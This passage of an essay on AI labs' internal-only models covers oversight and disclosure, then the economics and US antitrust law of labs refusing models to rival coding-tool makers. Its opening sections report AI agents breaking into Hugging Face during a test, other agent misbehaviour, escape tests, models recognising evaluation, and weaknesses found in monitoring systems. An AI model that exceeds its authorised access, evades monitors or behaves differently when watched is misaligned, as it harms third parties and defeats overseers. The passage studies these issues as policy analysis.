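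The broadest outside review is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. According to The Decoder, it documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. So the break-in at Hugging Face was unusual in scale, but agents had broken rules before, at OpenAI and other companies.

These publications are hard to compare. One lab reports a test that lasted a day and another describes a monitoring system, so the labs may not be answering the same questions. A standard set of questions would help even if labs revealed no more than they do now. Several laws already require reports about internal use, but Charnock and colleagues complain that the laws don't specify what the reports must contain.

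### Objections and replies

The people who use an internal model are employees, whom the lab hires, trains and can dismiss. This is a good reason to worry less about some kinds of misuse. A stranger who wants help with a biological weapon can sign up for a public chatbot, but would find it much harder to get a job at Alder. The lab's control over its staff is much less reassuring about the events of July, because no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Background checks on staff don't reveal what a model will do. In the scenario where a few people gain too much power, those people are the employees or their bosses.

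A more serious objection is that labs already monitor their internal models and understand them better than any inspector could. OpenAI had described how it monitored its coding agents before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The agents were taking a test, so they may not have been monitored in the same way as the ones that write OpenAI's code.

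Outsiders would not necessarily have noticed sooner. METR's investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack. There is better evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in advance. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix them. An outside expert can help by trying things that the people who built the system hadn't thought of, even without knowing it better than they do.

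Labs can also object that disclosure would help thieves and competitors. If Alder published exactly how its monitors work, an attacker could design a way around them, and perhaps a misaligned model that read the description could too. Charnock and colleagues accept this objection for specific safeguards. They think labs can speak more freely about their general methods for training models to behave well, because describing these usually doesn't reveal a particular weakness. For details too sensitive to publish, they would rely on confidential reports and secure document systems, as auditors do in banking.

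Confidentiality deals less well with the effect of disclosure on competition between labs. If Alder revealed that it had moved half its computing to internal research, Cedar might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such figures only to regulators or to reviewers bound by secrecy. Stix and colleagues would also tell the general public very little, partly to avoid speeding up the race. The public would then have to trust the people who read the full reports. This falls short of METR's original claim that people deserve to know what risks labs are taking on their behalf.

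Reporting could even make a lab less careful. If Alder must publish every problem it finds, it has a reason not to look very hard. Charnock and colleagues hope that confidential reviews will reduce this temptation. They also argue that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, because a false statement is risky only if someone can discover it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't check a report without access to the models and the systems around them. The objection is therefore a better argument for inspecting labs than for not requiring them to report.

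The remaining objection is that agents that misbehave in a test may not misbehave in ordinary work. OpenAI's agents in July were attempting hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and the main model was a prototype. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The UK AI Security Institute told its models to escape. These results are not a sound basis for estimating how often an assistant that reviews Alder's code will go wrong.

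But the agents did real harm in July when they broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's study of GPT-6 Astra began with something staff had seen in their own work, which the tests then confirmed. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In a May 2026 post listed on its overview page, Apollo warns that models may recognise when someone is evaluating them, which makes the results harder to trust. Apollo therefore asks for deeper access to the models' inner workings. Reviewers could learn more from complete records of ordinary internal work, but they can see those only if a lab agrees.

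## Does withholding a model shut rivals out of markets?

An inspector inside Alder could report what its best model does, but not whether Birch is losing customers because it can't buy that model. Whether Birch is losing customers for that reason depends on what Alder would gain by refusing to sell to Birch and how good Birch's best alternative is.

### When refusing a rival pays

Alder earns money on every request Birch sends, so it gives up that revenue if it turns Birch away. According to the Chicago argument, a lab with the only good model has no reason to do this, because it can collect the toolmakers' whole profit through the price of the model. A lab with close competitors can't charge that much. If Cedar's model is almost as good, Birch will switch to it when Alder's price gets too high. Most of the profit is then in the coding tool, and Alder can get it only by taking Birch's customers.

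Alder Code can also win customers because it avoids a double margin and can undercut Birch. Those customers should not count as evidence of foreclosure, which concerns customers who leave Birch because Alder has made Birch's tool worse or more expensive.

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described why a firm might use a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. Suppose Alder charges Birch more, and Birch passes the increase on. Some of Birch's customers move to Alder Code. Alder can then raise its own price, because its main competitor has become more expensive. Birch survives, but everyone who buys a coding tool pays more.

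### A worked example

Suppose Birch has $200 million a year in sales, and Alder makes $20 million a year from supplying it, after the cost of running the model. Alder Code earns a margin of 60% on its own sales. If Alder cuts Birch off and 25% of Birch's sales move to Alder Code, Alder gains $30 million a year (60% of $50 million) and loses the $20 million it made from Birch, for a net gain of $10 million.

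If Birch can switch to Cedar's model quickly, perhaps only 5% of its sales move. Alder then gains $6 million but still loses $20 million, a net loss of $14 million. Alder breaks even when about 17% of Birch's sales move, since 60% of those sales is roughly $20 million.

Alder also has a milder option. It could keep its newest model for Alder Code and go on selling Birch the older one.

| What Alder does | Birch's sales that move to Alder Code | Gain on Alder Code | Lost model margin | Result for Alder |
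|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts Birch off, and Birch has no good substitute | 25% | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million better off |
| Cuts Birch off, and Birch switches quickly | 5% | $6 million | $20 million | $14 million worse off |
| Withholds only the newest model, and Birch keeps buying the older one | 5% | $6 million | $1 million | $5 million better off |

The milder option is profitable even though few customers switch, because Alder keeps nearly all of its sales to Birch. Birch's best defence is to buy elsewhere. If Birch cut its purchases from Alder by more than 30%, Alder would lose more than the $6 million it gained.

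The percentages count only sales that Alder Code wins. If Birch lost 40% of its sales but most of those customers chose a tool made by Cedar, the cut-off would badly damage Birch and still lose Alder money. Alder's other customers might also leave because they expected to be cut off next. In the 25% case, the gain would disappear if those who left were worth $10 million a year in margin.

Stronger competition between labs would reduce what Alder loses by cutting Birch off, but would also make it easier for Birch to replace the model. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to push the price of running a model down towards cost, because the leading models perform similarly and customers can easily compare and replace them. If that cut Alder's margin on Birch to $5 million, Alder would break even on a cut-off when only about 4% of Birch's sales moved.

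### How concentrated the market is

Market share is the usual starting point for judging Birch's alternatives. In an annual survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to language models at the end of 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000. The three labs' shares alone contribute 2,770. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers shared the remaining 12%, and if the largest of them had 8%, the index would be about 2,830. US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

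The market has become more concentrated since then. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, puts Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, which gives a concentration index of about 4,070. Most of the increase comes from Anthropic's growth.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking calls for some caution. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, ranked the companies differently. Its survey, *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z polled 100 executives, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Menlo surveyed nearly 500 US decision-makers in 2025 and weighted their answers by the scale of each business's use. The different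 samples may explain some of the disagreement. Both surveys indicate a concentrated market, because a 56% share alone adds more than 3,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

The answer also depends on which market one measures. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) covers 162 businesses that named their main platform for building AI agents. OpenAI was the main platform for 33% of them, Google for 24% and Anthropic for 11%. Birch would care more about models for coding, where Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21% at the end of 2025.

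Customers may be able to switch easily even in a concentrated market. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for AI at all, so at least half of those that paid for AI paid both labs. These figures probably exaggerate how easily Birch could move, because paying for two chatbots is much easier than building a product that works equally well on two models.

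Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between models as minimal, and Narayanan and Kapur point to routing tools that let a developer change supplier without rewriting the code that connects to the model. Cursor went further and, according to Tully and colleagues, built its own model on Qwen, an open model from China. That protects Cursor if a lab cuts off its access, but a toolmaker that builds models also begins to threaten the labs' main business, which gives them a stronger reason to refuse to supply it.

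There is little sign in recent prices that labs can charge what they like. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens, the pieces of text that labs charge for, fell 21% in a month. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers. But an average can also fall because customers choose cheaper models, and Kharazian found that the most capable models still took 69.5% of spending. Anthropic seems to have had some room to hold its prices. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, the company was strict about discounts, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

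Menlo Ventures estimates that annual sales of the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding-tool market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. On those figures, the labs' share rose from about 22% to 71%.

This isn't good evidence of foreclosure, because independent toolmakers nearly tripled their sales and the labs were mostly still supplying them. The labs' tools may have been better or cheaper. But it makes a future cut-off more tempting, because when labs make most of the coding tools people buy, more of any business Birch loses will probably go to a lab.

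### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, that a lab's lead might be too short to matter. They are responding to legal scholars who think AI could be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so a lab with many customers might spread its training costs more thinly than any newcomer could.

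Goldstein and Salib reply that a company can come second at low cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $250 million in 16 months. Abilities also improve slowly as computing power increases, so a company that spends far less on training may be only slightly behind.

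Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million, with a better model that DeepSeek trained in late 2024 for just over $5 million. The lower figure leaves out the cost of the research behind DeepSeek's model. They accept this, but reply that OpenAI had research costs too and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's methods.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large customer base gives a lab a lasting advantage. Labs now improve their models largely by having them practise in virtual environments, so records of what customers ask matter less than they did. If they are right, a lab can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its model can do and no freely available model can. They compare this with a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so the first company to build a line would soon face competitors with much lower costs.

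This is a good argument against expecting one lab to control the sale of models for decades. It is less useful to Birch, because the essay sets vertical integration aside in a footnote. Six months may be too short for Alder to earn monopoly profits on a model, but long enough for Alder Code to win customers who then stay.

Followers may also catch up more slowly when the leader sells nothing. Some train on the outputs of the best public models, which they can't do with a model they can't access. They would have to rely on published research, hired staff and their own experiments.

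### How far behind the open models are

Birch's last resort would be an open-weight model, which it could download and run without any lab's permission. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. At any given time, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

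Open models are further behind on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute's estimate as four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer lag is probably closer to what Birch's customers would notice.

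Menlo Ventures reports that open models account for 19% of businesses' AI usage but only 4% of their spending. In *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) cites Menlo's average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of usage comes to about 4% of spending, so the low spending share mostly reflects how cheap open models are. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can limit what labs charge without winning much of the market.

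This limit on prices depends heavily on Chinese models. According to 岳, they account for 89% of US business spending on open models, and one family, Kimi, accounts for 61%. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning Chinese models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have removed most of the open models that American toolmakers pay for. Patience notes that Meta has since made toolmakers a little less dependent on Chinese models by releasing Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model.

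All these estimates compare open models with closed models that customers can buy. Nobody outside the labs has measured how much further ahead the internal models are. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Lambert estimated a gap of more than two months for Fable 5. Adding either figure to Epoch's four-month average would put the best open model roughly six to ten months behind the best internal one. This is only an illustration, because the two delays come from different years and may not be typical. The models that Mills described in November 2026 may well be further ahead.

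*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes a rule that would narrow the gap. A lab could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Alder could still run Alder Code on the new model before releasing it, so the rule would help Birch mainly by giving Alder a reason to release the model sooner.

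Birch can compete without the best model as long as its customers can't get a noticeably better tool elsewhere. If Alder keeps its newest model in-house and Cedar sells one that is nearly as good, Birch loses little. If Cedar also keeps its newest model for its own tool, Birch gains nothing by switching between them, and Alder's refusal starts to look like the 25% case.

### Whether a narrow lead favours hoarding

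Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, argues that a lab with a narrow lead may gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling it. In July 2026 he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in that position.

Kantrowitz no longer expected one or two labs to reach superhuman AI alone and sell it at a vast markup. Chinese open-weight models were competing with the labs' models, and Google, Meta and SpaceX were building models without much concern for profit. He thought five to seven labs might end up at the top, which would hold down per-token prices. The established software companies that a lab would compete with also seemed weak to him, because many had ageing products and were slow to change.

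The arithmetic supports half of this argument. A narrow lead keeps Alder's margin on model sales low, so Alder gives up little profit by withholding the model. But it also means Birch can switch to another model with little loss of quality in its product. Withholding is therefore profitable only if a small improvement in the model makes the product much better, or if customers who arrive during the lead stay after it ends.

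Small improvements may well matter in coding, where Tully and colleagues say users care little about price and will pay more for performance. Narayanan and Kapur argue that customers find products much harder to leave than models. Their example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 to work like a member of a customer's staff. As it works with more teams, it picks up knowledge about the company that nobody has written down. A customer that can't take that knowledge elsewhere may stay with Claude Tag even when another lab has a better model.

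The main reason for a lab not to withhold its newest models is the revenue it would lose. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so roughly $13 billion of that probably came from recent models. Anthropic would keep some of this if it closed its API, because some customers pay for products such as Claude Code. But Mowshowitz estimates that it has around $800 billion in computing commitments, which would be hard to meet without model sales.

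OpenAI would have less to lose than Anthropic from withholding a model. Narayanan and Kapur say that ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, while the API still brought in most of Anthropic's in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected the idea. He said of advanced AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands", and called the concentration of power with AI terrifying.

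Altman's statement doesn't bind OpenAI, and within months some of its employees were discussing internal-only models for safety reasons. A lab could have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold a model. But for now, a lab that stopped selling models altogether would lose a lot of business to its competitors. Selling older models and keeping the newest for its own products looks more profitable, and competition authorities would find it harder to detect.

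### Buying a toolmaker

Alder could also enter the market by buying a coding tool, in which case US merger law would apply. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. It covers purchases of customers and suppliers as well as direct competitors, and the government can act on a prediction of harm.

In the worked example, cutting Birch off loses Alder $20 million if Alder has no coding tool, but could bring in $30 million if Alder buys one that earns 60%. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies consider both whether a merged company could limit its rivals' access to something they need and whether it would have a reason to. If the company has more than half the market for that input, the agencies generally infer that it has monopoly power or is close to it. Anthropic passed that level in 2026 on Menlo's figures, and OpenAI did on Andreessen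 Horowitz's.

Courts want good evidence for the prediction. When AT&T bought Time Warner, the government argued that AT&T could threaten to withhold Time Warner's channels from competing television distributors and so charge them more. The trial judge rejected the case in 2018, partly because he did not trust the estimates of how many subscribers would switch to AT&T's own service. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. A case against Alder would depend on a similar estimate, the share of Birch's sales that would move to Alder's new tool.

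The government did better against Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines and had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests. Other companies developing such tests relied on Illumina's machines and had no good substitute. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that Illumina could disadvantage them and would have reason to, but it sent the case back because the Federal Trade Commission had applied too strict a standard to Illumina's promise to supply Grail's competitors on equal terms. Illumina then gave up Grail. Alder could make Birch a similar promise, but it would be of little use unless it covered new models.

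Many purchases of start-ups never reach this stage, because companies have to notify the government in advance only about larger deals. The threshold in 2026 is about $134 million. For deals between that and about $536 million, the requirement also depends on the size of the two companies. The purchase of a software or research start-up with less than about $27 million in assets and modest sales can be exempt, even if the buyer pays several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's reported $400 million purchase of Coefficient Bio is in that range, so whether Anthropic needed to notify the government would have depended largely on Coefficient's accounts.

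The government can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report. For example, Bazaarvoice, which sold software for customer reviews, bought its main competitor in 2012 in such a deal. The Justice Department challenged the purchase and won in court two years after it. In AI, two years is long enough for the buyer to move the staff to other work and close the product.

A company can obtain another's technology and staff without acquiring it in the usual sense. After OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and several researchers. A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers generally doesn't require advance notice to competition authorities, whatever the price.

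Merger law does not apply to a tool that a lab develops in-house, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. If Alder built its tool that way and then refused to supply Birch, Birch would have to rely on the law against monopolisation.

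## Does US antitrust law oblige a lab to share?

US monopolisation law would rarely force Alder to sell Birch its best model. The main provision, Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, makes it unlawful to monopolise a market or attempt to. Birch could sue without waiting for the government, and if it won, it could recover three times its losses. Congress didn't define monopolising, so judges have worked out the rules case by case. For the past two decades, they have mostly sided with companies that refuse to supply a competitor.

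The Supreme Court restated the two elements of the offence in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*). The company must have monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have gained or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct rather than through a "superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The Court added that charging monopoly prices is not in itself unlawful, because the prospect of charging them encourages companies to take risks. So Alder does not break antitrust law just by building the best model or charging a lot for it.

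### Whether any lab has monopoly power

In *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, describes two ways to prove market power. A plaintiff can show that the company raised prices well above the competitive level without losing much business. More often, the plaintiff defines a market, points to the company's share and the obstacles newcomers face, and asks the court to infer that the company has the power to raise prices.

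The Sherman Act sets no minimum market share for monopoly power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Courts today rarely find monopoly power below 50%, and a plaintiff's case is much stronger above 70%. Google had about 90% of general web searches when it lost the government's search case in 2024.

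No lab clearly has that large a market share. One survey of business spending gives Anthropic just over half the market and another gives OpenAI just over half, so a judge would probably trust neither figure. Brookings also pointed out in March 2026 that a toolmaker cut off by Anthropic could switch to equally capable coding models from OpenAI or Google.

Market shares also change quickly, which matters if Birch wants an order for future access. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp because the agency had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. TikTok had grown much larger during the case. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

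Birch might argue for a narrower market by claiming that it is locked in to Alder's model. In 1992 the Supreme Court let independent repair companies take Kodak to trial for restricting the supply of spare parts, even though Kodak faced plenty of competition in selling photocopiers. Customers who already owned a Kodak machine couldn't easily switch. But later courts have mostly confined this argument to customers who could not have foreseen the problem, and Birch signed terms of service that warned of it.

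Birch must also link Alder's conduct to a monopoly that Alder has or is trying to gain. If Alder has a monopoly in models, cutting off a toolmaker doesn't obviously protect that monopoly, unless the toolmaker was likely to train its own model or help customers switch to Cedar's. If Birch claims instead that Alder is trying to monopolise coding tools, it must show a specific intent to do so and a dangerous probability of success. In Trinko, the Supreme Court rejected liability merely for using power in one market to gain an advantage in another.

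Three labs could also refuse Birch separately without any of them being a monopolist. Brookings raises this possibility because the labs are all moving into business applications. Section 2 doesn't cover such parallel decisions. But if the labs agreed to refuse Birch, Section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply, and courts are much harsher on agreements between competitors.

### The freedom to refuse and the Aspen exception

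A company's general freedom to choose its customers comes from *United States v. Colgate*, a 1919 case about a soap maker that refused to sell to shops that cut its prices. The Supreme Court recognized this freedom only "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly", a passage quoted in a Justice Department report on refusals to deal.

In Trinko the Court wanted to keep exceptions rare partly because of the effect on investment. It also worried that judges would have to act as "central planners" who set prices and quantities, and that forcing competitors to negotiate with each other would make it easier for them to collude.

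The leading exception is *Aspen Skiing*, decided in 1985. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For most of the 15 years before 1978, they had sold a joint six-day ticket and usually divided the money by how many skiers used each mountain. That year the larger company offered to continue only if Highlands took a fixed 12.5%, well below its usual share. One of the larger company's directors admitted wanting to make Highlands an offer it could not accept.

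According to Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion for the Supreme Court, Highlands turned this down and tried to buy the larger company's daily tickets at full price to put together its own package. The company refused, explaining that "we will not support our competition". It also turned away skiers with Highlands vouchers, although these were worth the full price of a ticket. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury awarded it $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled.

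The Court upheld the verdict largely because the company had given up profitable ticket sales. Doing so also annoyed its customers, and the company couldn't give the jury a convincing business reason for it. The jury could therefore infer that the company expected to earn the money back by weakening Highlands.

Suppose Birch has paid for access to Alder's model for two years. Alder then cancels the contract, keeps selling to hospitals, and rejects Birch's offer to pay what they pay. These facts resemble Aspen Skiing if Alder has monopoly power and no good reason for treating Birch differently. An internal Alder message about not supporting the competition would greatly strengthen Birch's case.

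### How Trinko narrowed the exception

Trinko concerned Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York. A 1996 statute required Verizon to let competitors use parts of its network, but it filled their orders late or not at all. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of these competitors sued Verizon under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and described Aspen Skiing as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

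The Court relied on three differences from Aspen. Verizon had never dealt with these competitors voluntarily, so its reluctance was little evidence of its motives. It had turned down a price that regulators based on cost, whereas the ski company refused to sell to its rival even at its own retail price. And the ski company already sold lift tickets to the public, while the services Verizon withheld existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon" until the statute required Verizon to provide them.

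The last difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants access to an internal-only model. A court could easily compare Anthropic's Model 2, for example, with the inner parts of Verizon's network. The comparison is imperfect because a lab with an API already has a way to deliver a model, whereas Verizon had to design new systems before competitors could use its network. But the lab would still have to test the model and build safeguards for outside users, and perhaps nobody knows how to do that for the models that worried employees in late 2026.

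Part of Trinko could help Birch. The Court thought antitrust law had little to add because two telephone regulators had already fined Verizon and were monitoring its performance. No comparable regulator makes labs supply toolmakers, so Birch can argue that it has no remedy without the Sherman Act. A neutrality law with its own regulator would weaken that argument, although Birch would also need the argument less.

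### The profit test in Novell

The closest software case is *Novell v. Microsoft*. Novell made WordPerfect, the main competitor to Microsoft Word. In June 1994 Microsoft gave outside software companies a test version of Windows 95 and information about its APIs, built-in functions that other programs could use. Novell planned to use some of these functions to let people reach files anywhere on the computer without leaving WordPerfect.

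In October Microsoft withdrew support for those functions. Bill Gates wrote in an email that the change would give Microsoft's own Office programs "a real advantage". Novell had to write replacement code, and its new programs came out nine months after Windows 95. Novell said it never recovered from the delay.

Novell still lost. Gorsuch wrote for the appeals court that a plaintiff must show that the monopolist ended an existing, voluntary and presumably profitable relationship, and that it lost money in the short term by doing so in order to exclude a competitor. The law firm Akin Gump quotes the court's summary that the conduct must be "irrational but for its anticompetitive effect". Microsoft had made Windows slightly less attractive by withdrawing the functions, but it expected to gain more from Office. The court saw no sacrifice because the company gained overall.

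Oddly, the Novell test would make Alder safest in the case where it does Birch the most harm. In the earlier worked example, Alder came out $10 million ahead by cutting Birch off when Birch had no good substitute, so Alder would probably win. If Birch could switch quickly to Cedar's model, it would suffer far less, but Alder would lose $14 million, which looks much more like a sacrifice.

Birch could reply that Alder Code's extra profit shouldn't count, because Alder earned it only by disabling a competitor. The American Antitrust Institute, a group that favours stronger enforcement, made a similar objection when it asked the full appeals court to rehear Novell. It complained that the judges had let overall profit excuse Microsoft's conduct even if the company had no other legitimate justification. The Novell test does seem to excuse integrated companies too readily, since they can nearly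 always point to gains in the other half of the business. Still, courts need some way to separate exclusion from ordinary competition, because almost any company makes money when it takes customers from a competitor.

The result could depend on where Birch sues. Sandrock (2019), in *Competing Refusal-To-Deal Tests At 7th, 9th Circs*, calls Novell's requirement rigid and contrasts the approaches of two other federal appeals courts. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the labs, also requires a profitable past relationship and a short-term sacrifice. In a 2020 case about the chip company Qualcomm, it added that the defendant must already sell the product to similar customers, which would defeat a claim to a model nobody can buy. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, has been more generous to plaintiffs. In 2020 it revived a case against Comcast, holding that a possible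 business justification wasn't enough to dismiss the claim before the evidence was in.

Michael Kades, speaking as a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, criticised courts that allow a claim only where the firms had dealt with each other before, and then keep adding requirements. His criticism is persuasive for AI, because under such a rule a lab that refuses a rival from the first day faces less legal risk than one that supplies the rival for a while and then stops, so a cautious lawyer might advise Alder never to supply rivals at all.

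### Essential facilities

Some lower courts have recognised a separate ground for requiring a firm to share inputs that competitors can't do without. The idea goes back to *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railway companies together controlled the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis, and the Supreme Court required them to admit other railways on equal terms.

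The defendant in *Otter Tail* (1973) was a single company, Otter Tail Power, which supplied electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns wanted to run their own electricity systems, it refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The Supreme Court held that this was monopolisation. In *Trinko*, the Court later distinguished this case and the railway case from Verizon's, because the railways had acted together and Otter Tail already carried power for other customers.

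According to Project DISCO, a technology-policy blog, a court first used the name "essential facilities" in 1977. The best-known version of the doctrine came six years later in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.*, a case between two telephone companies. MCI had built its own long-distance network but needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers (Cudahy, 1983). At one point AT&T disconnected MCI's customers with a day's notice. A jury awarded MCI $600 million, which was tripled to $1.8 billion, but the appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount.

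Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup* lists the four elements that the court required:

- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

Birch can easily prove the denial, and if Alder already sells the model to others, Birch can prove feasibility too. The first two elements are much harder to prove. Birch couldn't train a frontier model itself, but Cedar has trained one, and Birch can download open models that are only months behind. A court would probably not call Alder's model essential while a toolmaker could build a good product on another one. Birch's case would be stronger if Alder's model could do something that customers insisted on and that no other available model could do.

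Feasibility is also difficult to establish for a model that Alder has never sold. A company can defend itself by showing a legitimate reason for denying access, and a genuine inability to contain the model would surely count as one.

Shishene Jing, a lawyer who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships, considers how the doctrine might apply to chips rather than models. She asks what would happen if Nvidia favoured the labs it has invested in, though she knows of no public evidence that it has. A case against Nvidia would be more promising than one against any lab, because Nvidia dominates the supply of training chips and demand far exceeds what it can make.

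Even the four elements may not be enough. In Trinko, the Supreme Court wrote of the essential facilities doctrine that "we have never recognized such a doctrine", and saw no need to recognise or reject it. Lower courts can therefore still use it, but a company that won on this ground alone would risk reversal on appeal.

### Self-preferencing and worse service

US law has no separate offence of self-preferencing. If Alder gives Alder Code faster answers or earlier access to a new version of the model, Birch has to bring a monopolisation claim, and courts usually treat this kind of favouritism as a partial refusal to deal. Verizon had filled its own customers' orders before its competitors', and the Supreme Court analysed the delays in the same way as the orders Verizon never filled.

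The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to software in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023). Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam had sued Facebook, partly for allegedly making competitors' apps work less well with its network. The court treated this allegation as a claim that Facebook had refused to deal with rivals on the terms they preferred.

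The rule also protects a supplier that charges too much. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that a telephone company charged them so much for network access, and its own customers so little for internet service, that they couldn't compete. The Supreme Court ruled that a company with no duty to supply its competitors doesn't have to leave them a profit, as long as its retail prices are not unlawfully low. So Alder could probably charge every toolmaker the same price for the model even if Birch made a loss at that price, as in the earlier $90 example.

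This is why Brookings thinks current law is unlikely to help app developers. Banning small disadvantages, such as answers that take 20% longer, would require a new statute.

### Conditions in the contract

Birch may have a stronger case if Alder offers to supply it on a condition. The classic case is *Lorain Journal*, from 1951. The only daily newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, refused to carry advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court found an attempt to monopolise, because the newspaper was using its hold over advertisers to take away the station's customers, rather than simply declining to help the station.

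Alder would be doing something similar if it offered its model only to toolmakers that stopped buying from Cedar. This would mainly hurt Cedar, but Birch would lose its choice of supplier. Courts call this exclusive dealing, and they generally ask whether it shuts the competitor out of a substantial part of the market, often 40% or more. Because the condition is part of an agreement, Section 1 of the Sherman Act can apply as well, and it doesn't require monopoly power.

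The Facebook case concerned two less sweeping conditions. A 2011 policy barred apps that ran on Facebook from linking to or promoting apps on competing social networks. The states compared this to Lorain Journal. The D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison because the policy covered only what an app did while on Facebook, and developers could still make apps for other networks. The states had also failed to show how much of the market was closed to Facebook's competitors.

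A 2013 policy barred developers from using Facebook's tools to promote a product that copied one of Facebook's core products, or to send user data to such a product. The states called this conditional dealing too, but the court treated it as a refusal to deal, because Facebook was declining to let competitors use its own facilities. The court also rejected the Justice Department's argument that the policies were fundamentally different from a simple refusal.

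Anthropic's clause against building competing products with Claude looks much more like the 2013 policy than like Lorain Journal. Its wording restricts what customers do with Claude, so they can still buy models from Google or OpenAI and build a competing tool on those. The narrower clauses from Google and OpenAI have the same structure. A lab would take a much bigger legal risk if it forbade customers to make a competing tool with any model, or to offer a competitor's model alongside its own.

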